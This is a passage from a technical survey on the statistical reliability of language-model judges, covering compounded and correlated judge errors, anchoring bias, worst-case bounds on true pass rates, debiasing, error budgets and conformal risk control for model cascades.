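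They recommend at most three stages, unless a worst-case analysis justifies more. They also propose limiting this chance to 30%, 10% and 5% for uses with low, moderate and high clinical risk, respectively. Three stages with a 15% error rate each already exceed the 30% limit. To meet the 5% limit, three independent stages would each need an error rate of about 1.7% or less.

The 39% is the share of summaries on which at least one judge errs. Li and colleagues describe it as the share that contain an undetected error, but some of the judges' errors would be false alarms. Removing the medication judge from the sequence would lower the calculated figure but leave medication errors unchecked.

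They state three assumptions:

- The error rates come from published agreement figures for structured tasks.
- The correlation between judges comes from research on language models in general, not from clinical measurements.
- Every pipeline is purely a sequence or purely a voting panel.

They say the results are preliminary and need calibration on real pipelines. The first two inputs are especially uncertain. The 15% error rate is based on intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, which measure how consistently raters score, not how often a verdict is right. The correlation of 0.6 is based on Kim and colleagues' finding that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That finding doesn't show how often both are wrong, which is what the correlation measures.

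For correlated errors in a sequence, Li and colleagues give this approximation, where r is the correlation between any two judges' errors:

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ × [1 + r × k(k − 1)/2 × e/(1 − e)]

They write that correlation increases the compound error, but their formula lowers it. A positive r makes the bracket larger than 1, so more is subtracted. The formula has the direction right, because errors that overlap affect fewer inputs. Its size is exact for two stages and unreliable beyond that:

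| Stages and error rate | Independent errors | Formula with r = 0.6 | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stages at 15% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 15% |
| 3 stages at 15% | 38.6% | 19.1% | 15% |
| 5 stages at 15% | 55.6% | 8.6% | 15% |
| 5 stages at 5% | 22.6% | −1.8% | 5% |

The last two results are impossible. The 19.1% for the paper's own example is also impossible, because the first two stages alone would err on 20.1% of summaries. The formula corrects for overlaps between pairs of stages but not for overlaps among three or more.

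The paper's formula for the error rate of a panel of three is P + r(e − P), where P is the majority's error rate if the judges err independently. At e = 0.15, P is 6.1% (the paper prints 5.7%, which omits the e³ term). Positive correlation weakens the panel, and r = 0.6 raises its error rate to 11.4%. The formula is equivalent to assuming that the judges act as a single judge in a share r of cases and err independently in the rest. Under the same assumption, the three-stage sequence would have a 24% chance of at least one error, which is within the possible range.

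Three judges that each have a 15% error rate could produce a wrong majority up to 22.5% of the time. The panel formula can't serve as a worst case, because for positive r it never exceeds the error rate of a single judge.

### Effective votes

The number of effective votes describes how much a panel's judges duplicate one another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation r, the number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

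Averaging scores from k judges whose errors have equal variance and positive pairwise correlation r leaves as much random error as averaging scores from k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. This formula comes from survey statistics. As k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) derives the same limit for large groups of voting classifiers.

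Kohli tested nine models on judging how one sentence bears on another, and r was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. A panel of such judges could not exceed about 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it had. The panel agreed with the majority answer of 100 people, used as the reference label, on 72.0% of the questions, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same error patterns voted independently. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a developer would need reference labels to know which judge was best.

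Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Ambiguous questions don't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

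Two other studies also found far fewer effective votes than judges. One, *SynthAVE* (2026), used a panel to validate product data for online shops and counted each combination of model and prompt as a judge.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Ignoring the correlation between votes makes results look more certain than they are. In Hossain and colleagues' panel, treating all votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, which would make confidence intervals about 40% too narrow.

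Asking one model several times gives even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of repeated Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. At those correlations, no number of repeats could give more than about 1.5 effective votes.

Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike in Kohli's test. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges voted independently, apart from one unstable method. Gupta and Joshi note that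 a method designed for correlated judges did help in another study.

The number of effective votes doesn't show whether a panel is more accurate than its individual judges. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains, the formula describes the averaging of standardised errors, not the accuracy of a majority. The two three-judge examples above both have 1.6 effective votes, but their majority error rates are 5% and 15%. The 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* had only 2.6 effective votes but was more accurate than any of its judges.

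### A cheap judge with a stronger fallback

In some sequences, a cheap judge keeps its high-confidence verdicts and sends the remaining outputs to a more expensive fallback judge. Compared with using the fallback for every output, this gains accuracy only where a kept verdict is right and the fallback's would have been wrong, and it loses accuracy where the reverse is true. If 1,000 outputs include 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second, accuracy rises by one percentage point.

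A cheap judge with a very different design might suit this purpose. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 rubric judgments that humans had also made. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

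The different designs made much the same mistakes. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the three language models' 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Doubtful labels may explain part of this overlap, since on the tests with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

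With these three language models as fallbacks, no sequence that began with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. The main benefit was lower cost, since on seven of the nine tests such a sequence could match the best language model for less than half the price.

### Anchoring on earlier scores

A pipeline can also make judges' errors dependent by showing one judge's score to the next, because estimates tend to move towards a value seen beforehand, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a wheel of fortune stop at a number. Their estimates were 25% when it stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

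Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in eight judges. Each judge scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it held no information about the text. Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. The size of the effect varied widely:

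| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |

The evidence that the number itself lowered the scores is weaker. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. For one summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each point added to the earlier score. Because every earlier score was a failing one, the judges may have reacted partly to being told that the text had failed, and the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would make a judge too lenient.

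A second experiment tested how seeing the earlier label affected error correction. GPT-4.1 rechecked 441 commercial messages that a smaller model had classified for compliance with messaging rules. The smaller model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it did not see the earlier label, but only 25 when it did. For the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues replaced the correct earlier label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without seeing a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 when it saw one.

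An instruction to ignore the earlier label prevented the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. A similar instruction did not reduce the drop in GPT-4.1's scores for the summary, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt where the workflow allows it. This removes the anchor, but judges with the same weaknesses will still make the same mistakes.

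## Theory: worst-case bounds when the error rates are not known

The corrections above need either trustworthy values of s and f or fresh human labels. An evaluator who has neither can still work out which true pass rates are compatible with the judge's verdicts and with whatever limits on its errors seem defensible. These rates form the identified set, which is usually an interval and doesn't shrink when the judge scores more outputs.

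### From one limit on the errors to two

The weakest useful assumption is that the judge errs on at most a share ε of the outputs under evaluation. The true pass rate θ is then within ε of the judged pass rate p. If p = 0.76 and ε = 0.12, θ lies between 0.64 and 0.88. It is 0.64 if the judge falsely accepts 12% of the outputs and 0.88 if it falsely rejects 12%.

Separate limits on s and f can narrow the interval. Suppose s is between 0.85 and 0.95 and f is between 0.10 and 0.30. The Rogan–Gladen formula, θ = (p − f)/(s − f), gives a value of θ for each combination, and the extremes are at the corners:

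| | f = 0.10 | f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| s = 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The most lenient judge within the limits gives the lower end, 0.71, because a lenient judge accepts the same share of outputs when fewer of them are good. The strictest judge gives the upper end, 0.88. This holds whenever p lies between the largest possible f and the smallest possible s.

The verdicts can also tighten the limits or contradict them. If p were 0.90, s would have to be at least 0.90 and θ at least 0.92. If p were 0.97 in a large sample, no true pass rate would fit, so the assumed range for s would be wrong for these outputs.

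Sometimes an evaluator knows only limits on the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge accepts a share p of all outputs, including a share s of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that θ, the true share of good outputs, lies between (p − f_max)/(1 − f_max) and p/s_min, where f_max is the largest possible f and s_min the smallest possible s. If p is 0.76, f is at most 0.30 and s is at least 0.85, the interval is 0.66 to 0.89. θ is at the lower end if the judge accepts every good output and 30% of the bad ones, and at the upper end if it accepts 85% of the good outputs and no bad ones. The paper places these results in a family of bounds for misclassified and contaminated data, which it credits to Horowitz and Manski (1995).

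### Boundedly bad judges

Limits on s and f usually come from a calibration set. The constrained-likelihood method of Shen and colleagues, introduced earlier, uses such limits to steady a single estimate, not to find the worst case. It has three steps:

1. Count the four combinations of human label and verdict in the labelled sample, and the two kinds of verdict among the unlabelled outputs.
2. Use the labelled sample to compute a 75% credible interval for each of s and f. This is a range that contains the rate with 75% probability, if every value was equally likely beforehand.
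3. Find the θ, s and f that make all six counts most likely, keeping s and f inside their intervals.

If the judge accepts 45 of 50 good outputs, for example, the method restricts s to between roughly 0.83 and 0.93. A 95% interval would be about 0.79 to 0.96. The limits tighten with more labels.

One test used Llama 3.1 8B to judge a small Qwen classifier on comments from the Jigsaw collection. The version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the average squared error by up to about 23%, though another method sometimes did better when the intervals were very wide.

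This gain, like those reported earlier, is in average accuracy. Two 75% intervals both contain the true rates only about 56% of the time, so their corners don't give a reliable worst case. The method also uses the same labels to set the intervals and to fit the estimate, which the paper's theory doesn't cover. An evaluator who needs a guarantee should use the corner calculation above with wider intervals, chosen so that both contain the true rates with the required confidence.

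### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Without human labels, a developer can still learn the error rates from how often several judges agree, if the judges' errors are independent. With three judges, the developer can measure seven rates: three acceptance rates, three rates of joint acceptance by a pair, and one rate of acceptance by all three. There are also seven unknowns, θ and each judge's s and f. Ameur and colleagues show how to solve for all seven when every judge has a positive J. Two judges are too few because they give only three rates for five unknowns.

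The method fails without independence. Suppose three judges agree on every output and accept 76% of them. If all three are perfect, θ is 0.76. But they could give the same verdicts by accepting any answer that sounds confident, and if confidence has nothing to do with quality, θ could be anything from 0 to 1.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that no pattern of verdicts avoids this problem, because judges that treat good and bad outputs alike could have produced any pattern. Assuming that good outputs receive at least as many votes as bad ones doesn't help, since the numbers could still be equal. A 95% confidence interval valid in all these cases must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

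Agreement among judges becomes informative once outside labels show how reliable it is. Suppose a calibration set shows that at least 90% of unanimously accepted outputs are good. If a panel unanimously accepts 60% of a system's outputs, and at least 90% of those are also good, then θ, the true share of good outputs, must be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

They applied their bounds to 1,000 responses, of which experts had labelled 65% toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each voted on whether a response was toxic, and θ here is the share of toxic responses:

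| Information used | Interval for θ |
|---|---|
| Number of "toxic" votes and the judges' average accuracy | 0.35 to 0.73 |
| Each judge's votes and measured accuracy | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| The same, allowing for chance in the accuracy estimates | 0.47 to 0.74 |

Recording only the number of votes nearly doubled the interval's width, because a vote from GPT-4 was much more informative than one from Claude-2. GPT-4 alone determined both ends of the second interval. For another 28,194 responses, the dataset contained only vote counts, and the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.

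The intervals are wide because the method treats each measured accuracy as a minimum. The expert labels alone would have given 0.65 ± 0.03 for the first 1,000 responses. The bounds are therefore useful mainly for unlabeled outputs, and only if the judges are at least as accurate on them.

Graded scores can narrow the interval without any new data. In a simulation with an average score of 0.57, the evaluator knew that good outputs scored at least 0.70 on average and bad ones at most 0.30. The average alone allowed θ to be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.81. But the highest-scoring 80% of outputs averaged only 0.69, below the minimum for good outputs, so θ could not be as high as 0.80. Using the whole distribution in this way narrowed the interval to between 0.48 and 0.78.

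### The dependence envelope

An evaluator can assume a limit on how dependent the judges are, which is weaker than assuming full independence but stronger than assuming nothing. Ameur and colleagues define a dependence envelope, Γ, for three judges, which limits how far the observed measures of joint agreement may depart from their values under independence. The identified set then contains every θ for which some set of judge accuracies fits the verdicts to within Γ.

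In the simulated example, the true pass rate was 0.525. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.502, with no indication that it was wrong. The envelope that matched the simulation gave an interval of 0.413 to 0.597, and an envelope half as large gave 0.457 to 0.547.

The verdicts alone can't determine Γ, for the same reason they can't determine θ. Γ has to come from human labels, tests on deliberately altered outputs, or a range fixed in advance. Without a defensible Γ, the recommended practice is to report how the estimate changes as Γ grows and not to certify any ranking.

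### When a judge's bias can be estimated at all

A similar problem affects attempts to remove a known kind of bias from pairwise preferences. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study the usual approach, which gives each answer a quality q and a feature x, such as 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge's preference for answer A over answer B depends on

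(q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

where c is the bias towards wordy answers and κ is the bias towards whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge treats a wordy answer as 1 point better than a terse one. The two could be equally good with c = 1, or the wordy one could really be 1 point better with c = 0. Raising c by any amount and lowering the quality of every wordy answer by the same amount leaves every predicted preference unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore separate the two. The position bias κ doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders.

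Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from four open models. They moved c by up to 1 from its estimated value and let the qualities readjust. The fit was equally good in all 48 sets, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Writing each answer in both a terse and a wordy version solves the problem. The two versions share q, so a comparison between them depends only on c and κ. The evidence about c rose from 10.8 to 172.7 nats, a unit of log-likelihood, as the sets grew. Even at 10.8 nats, the verdicts are about 49,000 times as likely under the best value of c as under the worst value tested. The design assumes that the extra words add nothing of value.

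Without such pairs, a correction for length assumes that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helped five inexpensive judges when the data was constructed to make this true. For example, the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B identified rose from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, a collection of summaries where longer ones tended to earn higher human scores, the correction lowered the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

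A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. The paper's rule applies it only if the corrected model agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labelled comparisons, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each number of labels. Those trials used only 60 sets of answers, however, so the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious, and with ten labels it applied the correction in only 34% of trials where length was unrelated to quality.

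### Outputs that the calibration set does not cover

Even a good calibration set may contain no examples of some kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues handle this by splitting the outputs into those that resemble calibrated examples and those that don't. The evaluator corrects the verdicts on the first group and assumes nothing about the second. If good outputs in the first group make up a share ν of all outputs, and the second group makes up a share u, then

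ν ≤ θ ≤ ν + u

The lower end of the interval, ν, assumes that every uncovered output is bad, and the upper end, ν + u, assumes that they are all good. In the example, ν is 0.445 and u is 0.20, so the interval is 0.445 to 0.645, which contains the true pass rate of 0.525. Applying error rates from short records to all the records gave an estimate of 0.431, which is below the interval.

Outside knowledge about the uncovered outputs narrows the interval. If the evaluator could show that between 20% and 60% of them were good, θ would lie between 0.485 and 0.565.

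Dividing outputs into many kinds makes the correction more precise but leaves more outputs uncovered. With 600 labels in the 48-kind simulation described earlier, only 21% of outputs belonged to kinds with at least five good and five bad calibration examples. Treating the rest as uncovered would leave an interval 79 percentage points wide. With 4,800 labels, coverage rose to about 80%, but the interval would still be about 20 points wide.

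### Rankings that hold for every compatible value

When each system has an interval instead of a score, some comparisons are certain and others aren't. A rank set lists the places that a system could occupy. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. For example:

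| System | Interval for θ | Rank set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 to 0.90 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 0.70 to 0.82 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.66 to 0.76 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 0.50 to 0.62 | 4 |

The evaluator can certify that A beats C and that D is last, but not that A beats B. If there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rates, there is at least a 95% probability that all the rank sets contain the true ranks.

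Ranking systems by the midpoints of their intervals gives a single order but no such protection. Ameur and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the midpoints were off by 0.025 in alternating directions. The rank sets contained every true rank in all 1,000, while ranking by midpoints never gave the exact order.

The intervals must also allow for tasks that resemble one another. In another simulation, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Tests that treated all 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of runs. Using the repository as the unit of analysis reduced this to 3.5%.

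Comparing two systems by their separate intervals can be too cautious when the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose the systems have judged pass rates of 0.76 and 0.69, with the limits on s and f used earlier. Their intervals are 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.60 to 0.79, which overlap. But if s and f are the same for both systems, the true gap is 0.07/J, which is between 8 and 13 points for every compatible J, so the first system must be better. The overlap matters only if the error rates might differ between the systems, which is the transport problem discussed earlier.

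### Bias-bounded evaluation

Another approach limits how much irrelevant changes can move the scores, without trying to estimate true quality. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The judge scores a batch of d outputs.
2. The evaluator makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting a response, and the judge scores the batch again. Repeating this gives the sensitivity, Δ, which is the root-mean-square distance between the original list of scores and the new ones.
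3. If Δ is too large, the evaluator shrinks all the scores towards a common centre, which reduces Δ in proportion.
4. The evaluator adds normally distributed random noise to every score.

The guarantee concerns two noisy lists of scores, one for the original batch and one for a randomly changed batch. The distance between them exceeds a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. It holds if Δ is less than τ√(δ/2) and the standard deviation of the noise, σ, satisfies

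σ ≤ [τ − Δ√(2/δ)] / √(2[d + 2√(d × ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)])

With 500 outputs, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be below 0.035. If a judge has Δ = 0.02, the evaluator could add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.006 to its scores. If Δ were 0.5, the evaluator would first have to shrink the scores to about 7% of their original spread.

The formula gives the largest allowed σ. Noise makes the two lists differ more, so the guarantee also holds with less noise or none. The protection comes from low sensitivity, which shrinking can always produce.

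Feuer and colleagues state that the method makes no claim about accuracy. A judge that gave every output the same score would have a sensitivity of zero and pass. The guarantee covers only the batch tested and changes whose average effect is no larger than that of the changes measured. Because it concerns random changes, it does not rule out an occasional large shift or a flaw that a model finds by training against the judge. The estimate of Δ could also be too low if the evaluator tries only a few changes.

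They tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot questions. After the procedure, the scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, so one would expect a high correlation. The correlation shows that the procedure preserved the judges' rankings, including any systematic favouritism.

### Choosing when the answer is an interval

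Suppose a team uses a system with a known true pass rate of 0.78 and is considering a replacement whose true pass rate is between 0.71 and 0.88. If the whole interval were above or below 0.78, the choice would be clear. Because the interval includes 0.78, the team needs a rule for choosing between the two systems.

Two common rules are to choose the option with the best worst-case value, called maximin, and to choose the option with the smallest largest regret, called minimax regret. Regret is the amount lost by not having made the best choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. Here they disagree:

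| True rate of the replacement | Regret from switching | Regret from keeping the current system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.10 |

Maximin favors keeping the current system, because the worst-case quality is 0.78 from keeping it and 0.71 from switching. Minimax regret favors switching, because the largest possible regret is 0.07 from switching and 0.10 from keeping. If a lost point of quality mattered twice as much as a gained one, the largest possible regret from switching would be 0.14, and both rules would favor keeping the current system.

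When gains and losses count equally, the minimax-regret rule compares the interval's midpoint, here about 0.79, with 0.78. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar midpoint rule for deciding who should receive a treatment. These rules use midpoints to limit the possible loss from a choice, whereas the midpoint rankings above were presented as the true order.

Both rules treat the ends of the interval as known. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) recommends using the estimated ends when the dataset is so large that sampling error no longer matters. A small calibration set doesn't meet that condition, even if the judge has scored many outputs.

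*Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies a stricter standard to a company that must assign a language model to each kind of work within a budget. The paper calls an assignment settled if it is the best affordable one for every set of model qualities consistent with the evidence. Its largest regret is then zero, so it is optimal under both maximin and minimax regret.

Checking this takes only two calculations. The first finds the best assignment using the estimated qualities. The second does the same with every chosen model's quality at the bottom of its interval and every alternative's at the top. If the original assignment is still the best, it is settled. For example, consider a single kind of work and two equally priced models with estimated qualities of 0.80 and 0.75. Intervals 0.04 wide would settle the choice, since the worst case is 0.78 against 0.77, but intervals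 0.06 wide would not, since the worst case is then 0.77 against 0.78.

### When the interval is too wide to decide

One objection to worst-case bounds is that they rarely settle a decision. Khosravi and Huo tested 210 combinations of data and budget from LLMRouterBench, a collection of model scores on many tasks. With a budget 1.25 times the cheapest possible, the typical assignment was settled only if the intervals were no wider than 0.046. With a budget eight times the cheapest, which allows many more alternatives, the intervals could be no wider than 0.003.

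Real measurement errors were much larger. In logs from a video service, the difference between clicks and likes implied a typical width of 0.128, and with intervals that wide, only 1 of the 210 assignments was settled. That width describes clicks rather than an automated judge, but the corresponding width for judges on LMArena, where people vote on model responses, was larger still, at 0.336. Assuming that the judge's error for each model was the same on every kind of work raised the tolerable widths by about a third but settled only one more case.

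They reply that an unsettled result shows what to measure next. Only the models and kinds of work on which the two calculations disagree can affect that comparison, so the company can spend its evaluation budget there. Scoring more outputs with the same judge won't narrow the intervals, because the new scores contain the same systematic error. To narrow them, the company has to measure the outcome it cares about. At the larger budget, assignments based on the raw logs achieved an average quality of 0.480. Correcting for which tasks each model had received raised this to 0.492, and using the true outcomes raised it to 0.526.

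The same reasoning applies to the choice between two systems. Learning that s was exactly 0.90 would narrow the replacement's interval from 0.71–0.88 to 0.77–0.83, while learning that f was exactly 0.20 would narrow it only to 0.75–0.86. Labeling good outputs first is therefore more useful, even though the initial range for f was twice as wide. If the labels showed that s was 0.90 and f was at most 0.25, the replacement's true pass rate would be at least 0.785, and switching would be right for every compatible value.

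## Error budgets: dividing a tolerated error among the stages

An error budget divides a tolerated total error into a limit for each stage, the reverse of a worst-case bound, which starts with limits on a judge's errors and derives the possible error in a conclusion. Engineers used error budgets long before language models existed, and different branches of engineering add up the errors in different ways.

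### Budgets in measurement, manufacturing and online services

Metrology, the science of measurement, uses uncertainty budgets. JCGM, the committee behind the field's standard guides, defines one as a statement of a measurement's uncertainty that lists the components and shows how to combine them. Its main guide, JCGM (2008), usually called the GUM, gives the rule for combining them. Each input has a standard uncertainty u, the standard deviation of its possible error, and a sensitivity c, the amount the result changes when the input changes by one unit. If the inputs are independent, the combined uncertainty is

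√(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …)

The variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen estimate is a budget of this kind, with p, s and f as its inputs. The rule assumes that the result changes roughly in proportion to each input, which is a poor approximation when the formula divides by a small and uncertain J. A 2026 amendment to BIPM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) deals with such nonlinear models.

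Manufacturers have a similar problem because parts are never exactly the intended size. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), a review written at Boeing, explains how engineers use the tolerances of a product's parts to predict whether it will fit together. They can also start from the deviation allowed in the finished product and work backwards to a tolerance for each part, as in an error budget.

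In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running online services, an error budget is the amount of failure that a service may use up over time. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service must answer 99.999% of its queries in a quarter, so its budget is a failure rate of 0.001%. An incident that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions until failures use up the budget. The target is deliberately below 100% because extra reliability slows development and users often can't notice it.

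Google's monitoring system counts failed queries automatically. A team that relies on an automated judge has no such count, because a false acceptance looks like a correct one until a person checks it. The team has to use human labels to estimate how much of its error budget it has used. It may also need separate budgets for different kinds of failure. Google points out that a missing profile picture and the exposure of a user's private contacts could produce the same number of errors but very different harm.

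### Adding errors: 11 points or 7

Suppose three sources of error can shift a benchmark average by up to 2, 3 and 6 points. Worst-case addition gives 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 points. The root-sum-of-squares method gives √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 points.

Worst-case addition gives a valid bound on the total error whenever each error stays within its limit, however the errors are related. But it requires tight limits. If a team tolerates 4 points in total and has four equal sources of error, worst-case addition allows each source 1 point, while root-sum-of-squares allows each 2 points.

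Root-sum-of-squares is justified when the errors are independent and centred on zero, because positive and negative errors then partly cancel. In the standard version, each error is also normally distributed with its limit set at three standard deviations, so the total stays within the calculated limit 99.73% of the time. Scholz calls independence probably the most essential assumption and notes that real assemblies fail more often than the method predicts.

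One reason is that production processes are often slightly off-centre. A common remedy that Scholz describes is to add the constant parts of the errors directly, combine the random parts by root-sum-of-squares, and add the two results. If half of each limit in the example is a constant bias, the biases add up to 5.5 points and the random parts combine to 3.5, for a total of 9. Correlation has a similar effect:

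| Assumption about the three errors | Combined error |
|---|---|
| Independent and centred on zero | 7.0 points |
| Half of each limit is a constant bias | 9.0 points |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | 9.2 points |
| All reach their limits in the same direction | 11.0 points |

The GUM illustrates correlation with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, all calibrated against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Their total resistance in series has an uncertainty of 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction. Root-sum-of-squares would incorrectly give 0.32 ohms.

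A shared calibration set has the same effect on judge scores. Suppose a developer corrects ten benchmark scores with the same estimates of s and f, and an error in those estimates raises every score by 2 points. The average is then 2 points too high, whereas ten independent errors of that size would typically shift it by about 0.6 points. JCGM advises listing the shared standard as a separate entry in the budget, so that the remaining entries are independent.

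If an analyst knows only that an error lies within ±a, the GUM also provides a way to convert that limit into a standard uncertainty. It treats every value in the range as equally likely, which gives u = a/√3. For a judge with f between 0.10 and 0.30, a is 0.10 and u would be 0.058. The analyst can then combine this uncertainty with others by root-sum-of-squares, but this relies on a probability assumption that the worst-case intervals in the previous section did not require.

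### Wrong results don't cancel

A budget for the share of wrong results needs direct addition, because a wrong answer to one input can't cancel a wrong answer to another. Consider three stages in sequence. Each either accepts an answer, which ends the process, or passes the input on:

| Stage | Share of all inputs accepted | Errors among accepted answers | Risk contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points |
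| 2 | 25% | 6% | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| Total | 95% | | 4.2 points |

The total error is 4.2%, which is 0.8 points under the 5% budget. This total is exact because at most one stage accepts each input, whereas the union bound gives only an upper limit. Root-sum-of-squares would give 2.4%, which is far too low.

The error rate among accepted answers is a poor guide to which stage needs attention. Stage 3 has by far the highest rate, at 15%, but that rate could rise to 23% before the total reached 5%. At stage 1, a rise from 2% to 3.3% would bring the total to 5%.

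### Compositional Conformal Risk Control

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a certification procedure, CompCRC, on this addition. The procedure applies to a cascade of language models, with the cheapest first. Each model's answer receives a confidence score based on the probabilities the model gave to the words or symbols it produced. This score takes the place of a judge's score. If it clears that model's threshold, the cascade returns the answer, and otherwise the next model answers the question. If no score clears its threshold, the cascade returns the answer with the highest score.

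The procedure has four steps:

1. **Construction.** The developer uses labelled questions to divide the total budget into local limits and to set the thresholds. Eight rules for dividing the budget combine three options: giving more to cheap stages, to stages that few questions reach, and to stages with high error rates. For each rule, a search finds the cheapest thresholds that keep every stage within its limit and meet minimum standards of accuracy and cost.
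2. **Selection.** A new set of questions determines which of these candidates has the lowest cost relative to its accuracy.
3. **Certification.** For each stage, the developer runs the whole cascade on n further questions and counts m, the number of wrong answers that the stage accepts. The stage passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than its local limit.
4. **Deployment.** The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. Otherwise, a fallback chosen in advance replaces it.

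The steps need separate data to avoid the winner's curse. The extra 1 in the certification formula has the same effect as adding one imaginary wrong acceptance, so a stage with a limit of 1.5% can't pass with fewer than 66 questions, even if it makes no mistakes.

Certifying a tight budget takes many labels. Suppose the three stages in the example have limits of 1.5, 1.75 and 1.75 points, and the developer tries to certify them on 318, 318 and 384 questions, the numbers that Sun and colleagues used. Each stage's true error is within its limit, but each has slightly less than a 50% chance of passing, and all three pass only about 11% of the time. With 5,000 questions per stage, all three would pass about 80% of the time.

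### A guarantee on average

Sun and colleagues proved that the expected share of wrong accepted answers is at most the total budget. The proof assumes that the certification questions and future questions are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same mix. It doesn't assume that the stages' errors are independent, because the contributions add exactly however correlated the errors are.

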